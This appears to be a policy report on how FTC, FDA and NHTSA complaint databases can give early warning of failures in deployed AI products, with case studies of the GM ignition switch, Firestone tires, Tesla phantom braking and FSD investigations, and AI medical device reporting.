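# Consumer Complaint Systems as Early Warning of AI Model Failures

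## How a complaint becomes a warning

A complaint repository is a regulator's database of reports about products or firms. Consumers, professionals and companies submit the reports, and agency staff read them for signs of fraud, defects or danger. Three US federal agencies run large repositories: the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for scams and bad business practices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical devices, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for vehicles. Many of the reports are spontaneous, meaning that someone chose to submit them rather than that they were collected by survey, audit or automatic logging.

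All three repositories are older than today's AI products, but they may now be among the first places where problems with those products show up. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm, so governments need some way to learn what happens after release. Laws written for AI cover little of this so far. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that California's law binds only a handful of frontier developers and covers only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control. A person who gets misleading information about a medicine from a chatbot therefore has to use the older channels.

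The relevant complaints are about behavioral failures, meaning harmful, false or unwanted conduct by a deployed AI system. Examples include a chatbot failing to discourage a user who talks about self-harm and driver-assistance software braking hard on an empty road. Billing errors, such as a chatbot company continuing to charge a customer after cancellation, do not count. Neither does fraud in which someone clones a grandson's voice to ask for bail money, because a person is misusing the system. The distinction matters because searching complaints for "AI" could return all four kinds together.

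### The three systems

The FTC, which protects consumers from unfair or deceptive practices, collects complaints in a database called Consumer Sentinel. The database takes reports from consumers and nearly 180 other sources, including state attorneys general, the FBI's internet crime center and companies such as Microsoft and Western Union, according to *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to Congress. Only law enforcement agencies can open the reports, but the public gets dashboards and articles about trends. Consumers filed 3 million fraud reports in 2025. A broader total, which also includes identity theft and disputes with banks, lenders and credit bureaus, was 6.5 million in 2024 (FTC, 2025). The agency uses complaints as starting points for investigations but does not intervene in individual ones.

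The FDA uses medical device reports (MDRs) to monitor how devices perform in use. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must file them by law. A manufacturer must report when it learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably contribute to one if it happened again. Patients, caregivers and clinicians can file voluntarily. The FDA receives over two million reports a year, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, and its *MDR Data Files* list 2,888,001 device records for 2025 (one report can involve several devices). Anyone can search the reports in MAUDE, a public database, after the FDA removes names and trade secrets. The FDA planned to replace MAUDE with AEMS, a platform for all the products it regulates, by the end of May 2026.

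The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act authorizes NHTSA to investigate defects and requires manufacturers to report and remedy any that pose an unreasonable risk to safety. Anyone, not only the owner, can file a Vehicle Owner Questionnaire (VOQ) online, by phone or by mail, and NHTSA posts all complaints on its website. NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics* show a total of 76,304 VOQs between April 2025 and March 2026. Manufacturers separately send the agency quarterly data, including counts of the complaints and warranty claims they receive and details of death and injury claims.

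### The path of one report

In September 2003, the driver of a new Saturn Ion told NHTSA that the engine had shut off three times when the driver's knee hit the keys, twice at 65 miles per hour on a freeway. The ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position, which cut the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. General Motors (GM) began recalling cars for this defect in February 2014. By mid-2015, the recall covered 8.7 million vehicles, and the company's compensation fund had linked more than 110 deaths to the switch. The complaint appears in the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit of NHTSA's vehicle defects office.

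Several steps separate a harm from a remedy, and the process can stop at any of them. After the harm occurs, someone has to notice it, attribute it to the product and report it. Agency staff then have to code the report, screen it, count it with similar reports, investigate and act.

The Saturn driver got through the early steps easily, because an engine that dies on a freeway is hard to miss and the knee and the keys pointed to the cause. Many other harms are harder to notice or trace. A person who takes false advice from a chatbot may never find out that it was false, and a driver whose air bag fails to open may attribute the injuries to the crash alone. Beliefs about the cause also affect official records, since the FDA classifies a device report as a death only if the reporter believes that the device was, or may have been, a factor. Even among people who notice a harm and know whom to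 blame, few write to a regulator. According to a figure in the FTC's testimony, 4.8 percent of mass-market fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.

The Saturn report was miscoded. Each report gets one or more event codes, the categories staff later use to search, count and route it. NHTSA's contractors filed this one under "Unknown or Other" and under the headlight switch. The driver's account was still in the narrative, the free-text part of the report, but a search by the ignition-switch code would have missed it. Consumers make similar mistakes, and the employee who did NHTSA's first screening estimated that 50 to 75 percent of complaints named the wrong part.

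At the time of the audit, that employee did all the first screening alone. Roughly 330 complaints came in each working day in 2014, and the employee spent seconds on each, passing about one in ten to a more specialized reader. NHTSA has since rebuilt the process. According to its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), complaints now go to the NHTSA division responsible for the manufacturer, and the division's staff read them daily. In 2019 the agency judged that 32,482 of 75,267 complaints, or about 43 percent, needed further substantive review. That share is much larger than the earlier one in ten, though the two may not measure quite the same thing.

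Analysts count reports to find a signal, which is a pattern strong enough to justify investigation but not proof that the product caused the harm. The count can be too low because miscoded reports drop out, or too high because of duplicates. When a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a patient all report the same event, the FDA's files hold four records of it.

NHTSA staff rank each hazard by severity and frequency to decide what to investigate. In the generic version of their matrix, a hazard that can kill and gives the driver no warning rates yellow at the lowest frequency and red at every higher one, while a hazard that causes only minor injuries never rates above yellow. The ranking helps only if staff follow through. In November 2007, the defects office considered a proposal to investigate air bags that failed to deploy in the Saturn Ion and the Chevrolet Cobalt, a car with the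 same ignition defect. It declined and did not record why. The screener who had been told to keep watching the issue left in 2008, and nobody took over the task.

Later reforms did not fix this. *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), a follow-up audit by the same Inspector General's office, found priority scores missing from 41 percent of the records on potential defects, including some about fires and fuel leaks. NHTSA aims to finish preliminary evaluations, the first stage of a formal investigation, within 120 days, but those the auditors sampled from 2018 and 2019 had been open for an average of 617 days, and those from 2021 for 296.

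Action may be a recall, a lawsuit or a public warning, and it can come before any investigation. In the year to March 2026, NHTSA recorded 38 new investigations and 1,008 new recalls. The agency attributes the gap to its regular talks with manufacturers, who often recall a product before a formal case begins. This makes the effect of complaints hard to measure from outside, because a recall that follows a cluster of complaints to NHTSA may have been prompted entirely by them or by the company's own warranty data.

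### Who files, and who can read

A voluntary report can cover almost any problem, including ones regulators didn't foresee, but someone has to be willing to write it. A mandatory report comes from a company with engineers and service records, so it can include far better technical detail. But a company only has to report events that it knows about and that meet the legal criteria, and companies have reasons to understate problems. NHTSA staff told the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General that some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" to avoid categorizing an incident as a fire. One manufacturer failed to report about 1,700 death and injury claims, and disclosed the omission itself in 2014.

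A duty to report doesn't guarantee speed either. The Association of Health Care Journalists summarized a study in the *British Medical Journal* of about 4.4 million device reports to the FDA from 2019 to 2022. Manufacturers filed 71 percent within the required 30 days and more than 9 percent over 180 days after the event. A patient could easily have reported the event sooner.

Public access to complaints matters as much as who files them. In February 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper was reconstructing a fatal Cobalt crash in which the air bags had not deployed. The trooper's report cites a search of NHTSA's website that found five complaints of Cobalt ignitions switching off on the road, three of which mentioned a knee or leg against the key. The trooper used these complaints to connect the ignition switch to the air bags. Two employees of the defects office read the same crash file that year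 and did not note the connection. A closed repository prevents this kind of help from the public. Researchers and journalists can see only the Consumer Sentinel categories that the FTC has chosen to publish, not the complaint narratives.

How long a system keeps complaints also matters. The FTC deletes Sentinel data older than five years unless a member agency asks to keep the data for litigation (*Consumer Sentinel Network News*, 2026). Such a rule would have deleted the Saturn complaint well before the recall.

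### What counts as early warning

A complaint system should be credited with a warning only if its reports arrive before other sources (the company's own data, the press, lawsuits, research) reveal the problem, they identify the right product and problem, and someone with the power to act on them does so. After a disaster, it is easy to find a complaint that described it, so finding one doesn't by itself show that the system gave warning.

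The Saturn complaint was early, reaching NHTSA 18 months before a GM employee's field report of the same fault in a Cobalt. It was only partly accurate, since the driver's narrative was right but the event codes were wrong. It also failed to prompt timely action, as the recall came more than ten years later.

Hindsight makes even this mixed result look better than it was. Between 2003 and the recall, NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the affected models, of which 72 mentioned an injury and 3 a death. Many of the complaints were about something else or too vague to use. Someone reading them in 2005 did not know which few mattered, so a complaint system can only be judged fairly by what a competent reader could have picked out at the time.

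### What a count of reports measures

Regulators and journalists often treat a rise in complaints as a rise in harm. Mengesha and colleagues explain why this is unsafe: a raw count mixes together how much people use a product, how often it harms them and how often the harm gets reported. As an equation:

reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting propensity

Exposure is the amount of use, measured in users, miles or conversations. Reporting propensity is the share of harmful events that are reported to a given repository. The equation leaves out duplicate and mistaken reports, which raise the actual counts.

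Suppose people hold a million conversations with a chatbot in a month, that 2 in every 10,000 do harm, and that 5 percent of the harmful ones lead to a report. That makes 200 harmful conversations and 10 reports. Any of the following might happen the next month.

| Change | Conversations | Harms per 10,000 | Share reported | Harmful conversations | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 2 | 5% | 200 | 10 |
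| Use doubles | 2,000,000 | 2 | 5% | 400 | 20 |
| Harm rate doubles | 1,000,000 | 4 | 5% | 400 | 20 |
| Reporting doubles | 1,000,000 | 2 | 10% | 200 | 20 |
| Harm rate doubles, reporting halves | 1,000,000 | 4 | 2.5% | 400 | 10 |

Reports double in each of the three middle rows, but for different reasons. If use has doubled, more people are getting hurt, but the product is no more dangerous than before. If the harm rate has doubled, perhaps after a model update, the product has become more dangerous. If reporting has doubled, the only change is that more people complain, as they might after a news story. The last row is the most worrying because harm doubles while the number of reports stays flat.

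Dividing reports by exposure removes one of the unknowns. In the doubled-use case, it brings the rate back to the original 10 reports per million conversations. It cannot distinguish a more harmful product from customers who are more inclined to report, since either gives 20 per million. It also requires a figure for exposure. NHTSA has a rough one because manufacturers must tell it how many vehicles they have built. The FDA says its reports alone cannot show how common a problem is, partly because it lacks information on how often devices are used. Mengesha and colleagues write that for most AI harms, figures on use either do not exist or are not public. They prefer to compare one period with another, since people's tendency to report cancels out if it stays constant. That assumption is reasonable for a product that gets little publicity but risky for one constantly in the news, because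 coverage can change how readily people report.

Complaint counts and harm can change at different rates, as the FTC's totals show. Consumers filed about 2.6 million fraud reports in 2024, nearly the same number as in 2023, but the losses they reported rose by 25 percent, according to the FTC. The share of people reporting fraud who had lost money rose from 27 to 38 percent. In 2025, fraud reports rose to 3 million, but the Sentinel team also added 70 data sources that year, according to the FTC's newsletter. The total alone cannot show how much of the increase came from more fraud and how much came from the added sources.

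## Vehicle complaints at NHTSA, from tires to driver-assistance software

NHTSA's complaint system is the easiest of the three to judge from outside. Anyone can read the complaints, each formal investigation opens and closes with a public summary of the evidence, and the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) regularly audits the agency's defects office. DOT OIG testimony from 2014 lists audits from 2002, 2004 and 2011, and at least four more have followed. The record also shows how the worrying reports changed with the product, from tires that came apart in 2000 to software that drove through red lights by 2025.

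### From questionnaire to recall

An investigator who suspects a defect after reading complaints opens an internal record called an issue, looks for similar complaints and company data, and gives the issue a color from the severity-and-frequency matrix and a rank among the other active issues. Issues that score red, or that the office considers high interest, go to the division chief and then to a weekly "Hot Issues" meeting, where the office's leaders decide whether to open a formal investigation. The 2023 audit, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process*, describes these steps and notes that the office has not defined high interest. Staff told the auditors that press coverage or a connection to driver-assistance software could make an issue high interest. No set number of complaints opens a case, according to an archived agency page, *NHTSA's Process for Issuing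 a Recall*.

A formal case usually starts with a preliminary evaluation. Investigators send the manufacturer an information request for production figures, complaints, warranty claims, crash reports and the company's own analysis. They can then close the case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, a longer stage of tests and detailed technical work that the agency aims to finish within 365 days. The manufacturer can announce a recall at any point. NHTSA's lawyers told the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General that, to force a recall, the agency has to establish that the hazard is severe and show either how often it occurs or what causes it. Few drivers can identify a root cause, although the Saturn owner whose knee hit the keys came close, so complaints are most useful for showing how often a hazard occurs.

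Besides filing a complaint, anyone can petition NHTSA to decide whether a vehicle has a safety defect, and the law gives the agency 120 days to answer. The 2023 auditors found one petition from 2018 that NHTSA took 331 days to grant and another that it took 695 days to deny.

### Firestone and the reports companies owe

In August 2000 Bridgestone/Firestone recalled 14.4 million tires, about 6.5 million of them still in use, because the treads could peel off at speed. Ford had fitted many of them to its Explorer, an SUV that could roll over when a tire failed. In September NHTSA told Congress that it had received 46 reports about the tires over the nine years before 2000, and that these had not seemed to justify an investigation. In February 2000 a Houston television station, KHOU, broadcast a story about fatal crashes. More reports followed, and NHTSA had 90 by the time it opened a case in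 May.

The complaints therefore gave no early warning. Some had already been filed, but the press found the pattern first, and the number of complaints rose only after the broadcast. The companies had injury claims and warranty records that could have shown the problem sooner, but they had little duty to share them. Congress responded within months by passing the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act, which authorized NHTSA to demand such records.

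The result was Early Warning Reporting, a quarterly feed from manufacturers. Part of it is counts of consumer complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and reports from dealers. NHTSA can't trace a count to particular cars without asking the company for more information. The rest is documents about specific incidents: every claim of death or injury, and "non-dealer field reports", which describe failures reported to the manufacturer by sources such as its own employees. Staff considered the field reports the most valuable part because they can provide a technical basis for an investigation, though some manufacturers send only a few lines and others send a full analysis of the cause.

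The 2015 audit found that the counts were close to useless. Manufacturers had to sort problems into 24 codes, though an average vehicle may have more than 15,000 components. A faulty air bag part inside a seat could be filed under air bags, seats or the electrical system, and NHTSA staff generally did not advise companies which to choose. The agency had never used its power to inspect manufacturers' records, and the office's director said it relied on the "honor system". One maker of recreational vehicles left out required reports for about ten years. NHTSA discovered the omission in 2004 but took no action until 2014.

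A more basic flaw was that the office ran four statistical tests on the counts without consistently working out what the results would look like if no vehicle had a defect. Without that baseline, it could not tell a meaningful trend from random variation. Companies also report quarterly, so even a real trend could be months old. Half of the eight advanced screeners said this delay made them less likely to use the data.

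### How NHTSA missed the ignition switch

The GM ignition switch was a test of both channels, and by volume neither fell short. Besides the 9,266 consumer complaints, NHTSA had roughly 15,600 field reports from GM on the affected models, sent between 2003 and 2013, along with some 2,000 reports of deaths and injuries. The trouble was that reports of the same fault sat in different places:

| Date | Report | Category |
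|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | Saturn driver's knee hits the keys and the engine stops | Unknown or Other; headlight switch |
| March 2005 | GM employee's knee does the same in a Cobalt | Engine and Engine Cooling |
| February 2007 | GM bulletin on keys turning inadvertently | Steering |
| May 2007 | GM employee's knee does the same in a Pontiac Solstice | Electrical |
| 2007 | Fatal Cobalt crash, with the state trooper's report attached | None of the listed components |

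NHTSA's contractors chose the categories for the first report, and GM chose the rest. A search under any one category would have found only one odd event.

Some complaints described a defect clearly enough that no search was needed to find it. In June 2005 a Cobalt owner sent NHTSA a copy of a letter to GM about a car that had shut off three times on the road. The owner called the problem "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one," and the dealer's service manager had reproduced it by putting a knee against the keychain.

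Screening was weakest just before the recall. From 2013, when the office began requiring notes on each review, to February 2014, it received 926 complaints about the affected cars. The first screener forwarded 27 of them, or 3 percent, compared with the usual 10 percent. Eleven of the 27 alleged that front air bags had failed to open, and the advanced screeners set them aside with notes such as "minimal hazard". Three screeners assigned to air bags had no training in them. The agency's software also could not read the .docx files that GM began sending in 2012. As a result, staff reviewed only one of 13 field reports that may have described the defect, and they noticed the file problem only after the recall.

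Better counting might not have helped. In 2007 an air bag investigator compared complaint rates and found that air bags in the Cobalt and the Ion failed to open about as often as those in similar cars. In 2010 the same investigator found that the rate was falling. Both comparisons were reasonable, and both counted against an investigation. But they rested on the assumption that the air bags themselves were faulty, and they left out the complaints about stalling engines, which pointed to the ignition switch. The panel that rejected an investigation in 2007 believed that the air bags had stayed shut because drivers were unbelted and the cars had left the road, and nobody on it appears to have known that turning the key could disable them.

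The office's officials also preferred cases likely to end in a recall, and about 70 percent of investigations in 2011 and 2012 did. One division chief feared that too many fruitless cases would damage the office's credibility with manufacturers. Screeners learned to anticipate these preferences, and one described using a "gut feeling" to judge which cases the office would pursue. In 2013 the office declined 32 of 56 proposals on light vehicles and recorded no justification for 18 of the refusals. An office can achieve a high success rate by choosing its cases well or by avoiding uncertain ones, such as the ignition switch before anyone understood the problem.

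### What later audits found

Later audits describe an agency whose practices changed more slowly than its structure. In February 2016, DOT OIG (2016) found that the office still did not consistently apply fixes it had agreed to after the 2011 audit, and had written a training plan but not carried it out. Two years later, DOT OIG (2018) found weaknesses in how NHTSA monitored recalls after manufacturers announced them.

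By then NHTSA had reorganized. According to NHTSA's *Advancing Safety by Addressing Defects and Raising Awareness*, the main changes were to merge screening with investigation, so that one division follows a problem from start to finish, and to buy text-search software. Both changes address failures in the GM case. A division that covers a manufacturer can see its stalling and air bag complaints together, and a text search for "knee" would have found the reports in the table above regardless of their codes.

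The 2023 audit nevertheless found that 26 of 27 sampled investigations from 2018 and 2019 had missed their deadlines, as had seven of eight from 2021. Engineering analyses from the earlier group had been open for an average of 1,001 days. The office's staff grew from 54 to 88 between 2016 and 2021, while the number of new investigations barely changed. Staff blamed the delays on the volume of correspondence, manufacturers' requests for extensions, and the time leaders needed to word petition denials tactfully.

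Even the highest-priority issues were reviewed slowly. The auditors rechecked the two highest-ranked issues from each of the five divisions after more than eight months. Five of the ten were still under review, including three with a red score. A red score does not oblige the office to investigate. In another case, staff decided against an investigation because they expected the manufacturer to act. Four months later, the manufacturer had done nothing and could not remember the conversation with staff.

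The auditors accepted that NHTSA's informal talks with manufacturers also produce recalls, but pointed out that the office often kept no record of those talks. It is hard to say whether the office has improved since. All 12 of the audit's recommendations were still open when it was published, and DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists no audit of NHTSA among the 22 that DOT OIG issued between October 2025 and March 2026.

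### Crash reports for automated driving

In 2021 NHTSA began requiring a second set of reports from companies, under its Standing General Order on crashes involving automated driving. The order covers Level 2 systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which can steer and control speed while the driver watches the road and stays responsible. It also covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which do the driving themselves. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, a company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash had one of several serious results, including a death, a trip to the hospital or an air bag opening.

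This feed is much faster than Early Warning Reporting. Companies have five days to report the most severe crashes and report the others monthly, according to a May 2026 NHTSA notice. The feed has also become narrower. NHTSA amended the order for the third time in April 2025, and since that June companies no longer have to report a crash involving a Level 2 car merely because the car was towed. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the department should be strengthening the program instead.

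Outsiders can see only part of what NHTSA receives. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) used the filings to identify three more US deaths in crashes where a Tesla driver-assistance system was reportedly on, but redactions limited what they could learn about the crashes.

The order is designed to cover only crashes, so if software brakes for a shadow and nobody hits anything, the company has nothing to report. NHTSA learns of such events mainly through voluntary reports from drivers, and its longest Tesla investigation began with those reports.

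### Phantom braking

Drivers call it "phantom braking" when a car slows sharply for no visible reason. In the Tesla case, it happened with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead. Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more ambitious Level 2 system, both include this feature. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed the case, describes a typical complaint in which a car at highway speed loses 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road, and the driver presses the accelerator to override the braking.

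That range runs from mild braking to nearly the hardest stop a car can make. Losing 10 miles per hour over three seconds is about 0.15 g, while losing 20 in one second is about 0.9 g. CBS News' *Tesla faces safety investigation into "phantom braking" after surge of complaints* quotes an owner who had felt everything from a slight loss of speed to full emergency braking.

A likely contributor was Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone. Experts cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tesla 'phantom braking' issue is focus of federal safety probe*, a republished Washington Post story, said that cameras misjudge distance more easily than radar does. The Post found that about a third of the slowdowns happened on two-lane roads or highways in situations such as a truck approaching in the distance. NHTSA writes only that some of the behavior in Tesla's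 data "aligned with" the switch.

The complaints rose in two steps. The Post's counts, converted here into weekly rates, show how steep they were:

| Period | Complaints | Per week, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| The 22 months to the end of October 2021 | 34 | 0.4 |
| November 2021 to January 2022 | 107 | 8 |
| Two weeks after the Post's article of February 2, 2022 | 250 | 125 |

The second jump is a clear case of stimulated reporting, a rise caused by publicity rather than by more harm. The first is harder to explain. It began days after Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars over a similar braking fault in FSD, and NHTSA notes that complaints coincided with that recall too. But the camera-only cars had been on the road for a few months by then, and Tesla was selling more of them, so the harm rate and the exposure may both have risen.

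NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE22002, on February 16, 2022, two weeks after the article, citing the trend in complaints. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) reports 354 complaints over nine months and estimates that 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022 were affected. The document closing the case lists 99 complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 on the day the case opened, 40 fewer than the agency announced at the time.

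The opening document lists the identification numbers of all 354 complaints, and NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists those of the final 1,182. Comparing the lists accounts for the difference. The closing list omits 41 of the original complaints and adds one from the same period, number 11447424, leaving 314 from that period. NHTSA gives no reason for the changes. One guess is that staff reread the narratives and removed reports about automatic emergency braking, a separate system that the closing document excludes. About 88 percent of the complaints that led NHTSA to open the case were still part of it four years later.

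Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. NHTSA sent its first information request that May and a second in July 2024. Around 870 of the 1,182 complaints, nearly three quarters, arrived after the case opened, but complaints later became rare. The closing document lists 45 reported incidents for 2024, 19 for 2025 and 3 for the first half of 2026.

In May 2024 the owner of a 2023 Model Y emailed the agency to say that the car still braked for no reason and that a service center had called this a known characteristic. In internal emails released as NHTSA's *Another TESLA Phantom Braking Complaint* (2024), a staff member forwarded the message, writing "I am not sure if there is anything that we can do", and suggested that filling out a VOQ might satisfy the owner. Staff logged the complaint as number 11589345, which does not appear on the closing list. The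 investigation covered only 2021 and 2022 models.

#### What Tesla already had

By the end, NHTSA had 1,182 complaints and Tesla's records contained 25,731, about 22 for each one that reached the agency. NHTSA gives a combined total of 25,900 after removing duplicates. If the duplicates are complaints that both held, the overlap can be worked out:

1,182 + 25,731 − 25,900 = 1,013

On that reading, which is an inference and not a figure NHTSA published, Tesla had its own record of about 86 percent of the complaints in the government's file and no record of the other 169. The numbers don't show who received a given complaint first, but they suggest that most people who wrote to the government also told the company, and that many more told only the company.

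The closing document also counts 3,547 distinct vehicles. If that figure covers all 25,900 reports, there was an average of about seven per car, and the reports may come from a fairly small group of owners with a recurring problem. Those vehicles would be half a percent of the 695,000 that NHTSA eventually included.

#### Closing the case

NHTSA closed the evaluation on June 29, 2026, without requiring anything of Tesla. The evaluation had taken 1,594 days; the target was 120. The agency found no collisions. The cars had stayed in their lanes, and the gap to the vehicle behind had not shrunk enough to cause a crash. The agency judged the demonstrated hazard low but added that closing the case did not mean it had found that no defect exists.

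This conclusion is reasonable on severity. Nearly 26,000 records without a crash are hard to reconcile with a serious danger, although the Post's story mentions at least one complaint that reported an injury and NHTSA lists none. The fall in complaints is weaker evidence. The software updates may have worked, but publicity also faded, and some drivers stopped using the feature. One Pennsylvania owner told the Post that they stopped using cruise control on the drive to Philadelphia after about eight incidents, including drops from around 70 to 40 miles per hour. Drivers like this stop filing complaints whether or not the software improves. The closing document does not include the number of miles driven with the system on, which would help to separate these explanations.

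The complaints were largely accurate. The narratives identified the product, the feature and the circumstances, and Tesla's own records described the same behavior. They gave early warning to the public and the regulator, since 99 had accumulated a month before the Post's article, but probably not to Tesla, which had already recalled other cars for a similar fault. Their effect is the least certain. They led to an investigation within about three and a half months, which is fast compared with the GM case, but the fixes came before NHTSA had asked Tesla its first formal question. Complaints, press coverage, the opening of the case or Tesla's own data could each have prompted those fixes.

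### Full Self-Driving and red lights

Complaints had a smaller share in the next big Tesla case. On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25012, into FSD breaking traffic laws, covering about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists consumer complaints, reports under the crash order and media reports as the prompts. Complaints supplied 44 of the 58 incidents, and the other two sources supplied the remaining 14. Only 3 of the complaints involved a crash, compared with 11 of the other 14 reports. Together the incidents injured 23 people.

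Most of the reports described a car entering an intersection against a red light or moving into a lane of oncoming traffic. Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. Investigators thought the failure might be repeatable, based on that pattern and early work with the state's police and transportation authority. Tesla has since acted to address the problem there. A handful of reports from one intersection can be better evidence of a software fault than hundreds scattered across the country, because chance and careless driving are less likely to explain a cluster.

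Tesla says an attentive driver must supervise FSD at all times, so a driver who lets it run a red light is responsible. NHTSA is therefore investigating whether the software sometimes acts too suddenly for supervision to work. Drivers' narratives are useful for this, since some drivers complained that the car gave no warning of what it was about to do. But a driver's estimate of how much time there was to react is much less reliable than the car's log.

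NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent to Tesla that December, shows how much the complaints leave out. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 reports filed under its crash-reporting order and 4 media reports. It asked Tesla for monthly miles driven with FSD on, and for the software version, map data, alerts and video from each incident. With the mileage, the agency could calculate an incident rate, and with the version numbers it could check whether an update had caused or fixed the problem. In a June letter, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained of dangerous gaps in the agency's data on automated vehicles, citing a Reuters investigation into Tesla's safety statistics.

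The investigation's latest reported stage is still the preliminary evaluation. In March 2026, the electric-vehicle news site Electrek described it as one of three open federal investigations into FSD. Another, into how FSD performs in glare, fog and other poor visibility, had just advanced to an engineering analysis. That case is based on nine crashes, one of them fatal, and NHTSA lists no consumer complaints in it.

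| Behavior under investigation | Complaints to NHTSA | Records from Tesla | Crash-order and media reports | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom braking, at closing | 1,182 | 25,731 | none listed | 0 |
| Traffic violations, at opening | 44 | not yet requested | 14 | 14 |
| Poor visibility, at upgrade | 0 | 2 | 7 | 9 |

The most dangerous of the three behaviors produced the fewest complaints, plausibly because it is the hardest for drivers to notice. Any driver can feel a car brake for no reason, and an attentive one can see that a light is red. But a driver whose car has failed to detect a pedestrian through glare may have no sign of trouble until the impact, and by then the event belongs in a crash report.

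## Medical device reports at the FDA and what they show about AI devices

Drivers write their own complaints to NHTSA, but a patient with a faulty medical device is more likely to call the manufacturer, whose staff then decide whether the law requires them to tell the FDA. Although patients can report to the agency directly, companies write most of the reports it receives about AI devices, so the rules for companies determine much of what its files contain.

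### Who must report, and by when

The rules are in Part 803 of the FDA's regulations. A guide for device companies by Chen (2026), in *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)*, sets out the main duties:

| Who files | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either | 30 days, or 5 days if the event calls for urgent action |
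| Importers | Deaths and serious injuries | 30 days |
| Hospitals and other facilities | Deaths and serious injuries | 10 working days for deaths |
| Patients, caregivers and clinicians | Whatever they choose | None |

The time limit for reporting begins when the filer learns of the event, which may be long after it happened. Doctors who treat outpatients have no duty to report, so the FDA learns of an error in their practice only if someone reports it voluntarily or tells the manufacturer.

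Poor design, bad labeling and user error can all make an event reportable, even if the device did not break (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*).

Reports of malfunctions that have not yet hurt anyone are the FDA reporting system's best chance of an early warning. Babic and colleagues describe two such reports about the WAVE Clinical Platform, software that lets hospital staff follow patients' heart monitors from elsewhere. In both cases the software failed to send emergency alerts to the intended recipients. No patient was seriously harmed, so the FDA had a report of a potentially fatal fault before it had killed anyone. Babic and colleagues do not say what the manufacturer or the FDA did next, so it is unclear whether the reports led to a fix.

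### Summary reports and the injuries they hid

An ordinary device report describes one event. A summary report groups many events, which saves paperwork when a problem is already well understood. But it leaves out the individual narratives, so nobody can reread them later to check a new suspicion.

For decades the FDA let some manufacturers send quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports, under a program called alternative summary reporting. The program concealed severe injuries from the public, according to Kenner (2026) in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, an article for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. The FDA ended the program in 2019. This failure differs from the ones at NHTSA because manufacturers had told the regulator about the injuries, but patients and doctors checking a device's history could not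 see the reports.

A study published in the *British Medical Journal* in November 2026 found that the FDA continued to allow summary reports after 2019 through exemptions it never made public. Kenner reports that in 57 percent of the summary reports, the filer described an event with no identified problem in the device or its use, and that in 38 percent, the entry for the device problem was "insufficient information". Eleven percent wrongly stated that they covered a single event, and anyone who counted each of those reports as one event would have missed nearly 12,000 events.

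Many AI devices are eligible for a similar arrangement that covers only malfunctions. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 552 of the 903 devices they studied were eligible. The FDA permits the least detailed reporting for this group, which included 37 of the 43 devices that manufacturers later recalled. Eligibility doesn't mean that a manufacturer filed summaries, and the link to recalls weakened once the researchers adjusted for other differences between the devices.

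### Has MAUDE moved to AEMS?

The FDA launched AEMS in March 2026 with reports on drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food. It had not yet added device reports as of May 7, a few weeks before its target date for doing so, according to Boldrick and Fitzgerald's *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction to the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring* (2026).

The evidence that device reports arrived later is weak. On June 4, Chen wrote that the FDA had moved the historical data and was processing new device reports in AEMS. But the guide gives no date for the move beyond the agency's target, and it advises companies to search both systems while MAUDE stays open. In July the FDA's page on AEMS still described the agency as "implementing" the system for devices and other products. At least part of the move had probably happened by late 2026, without a clear announcement that it was complete.

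MAUDE's public search page covers only the previous ten years and returns at most 500 records at a time, as Boldrick and Fitzgerald note. AEMS should reach back to 1986 for devices, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). The FDA also promised to publish reports in real time, which would shorten the wait between filing and publication, but not the time a manufacturer takes to learn of a problem or the 30 days it then has to file.

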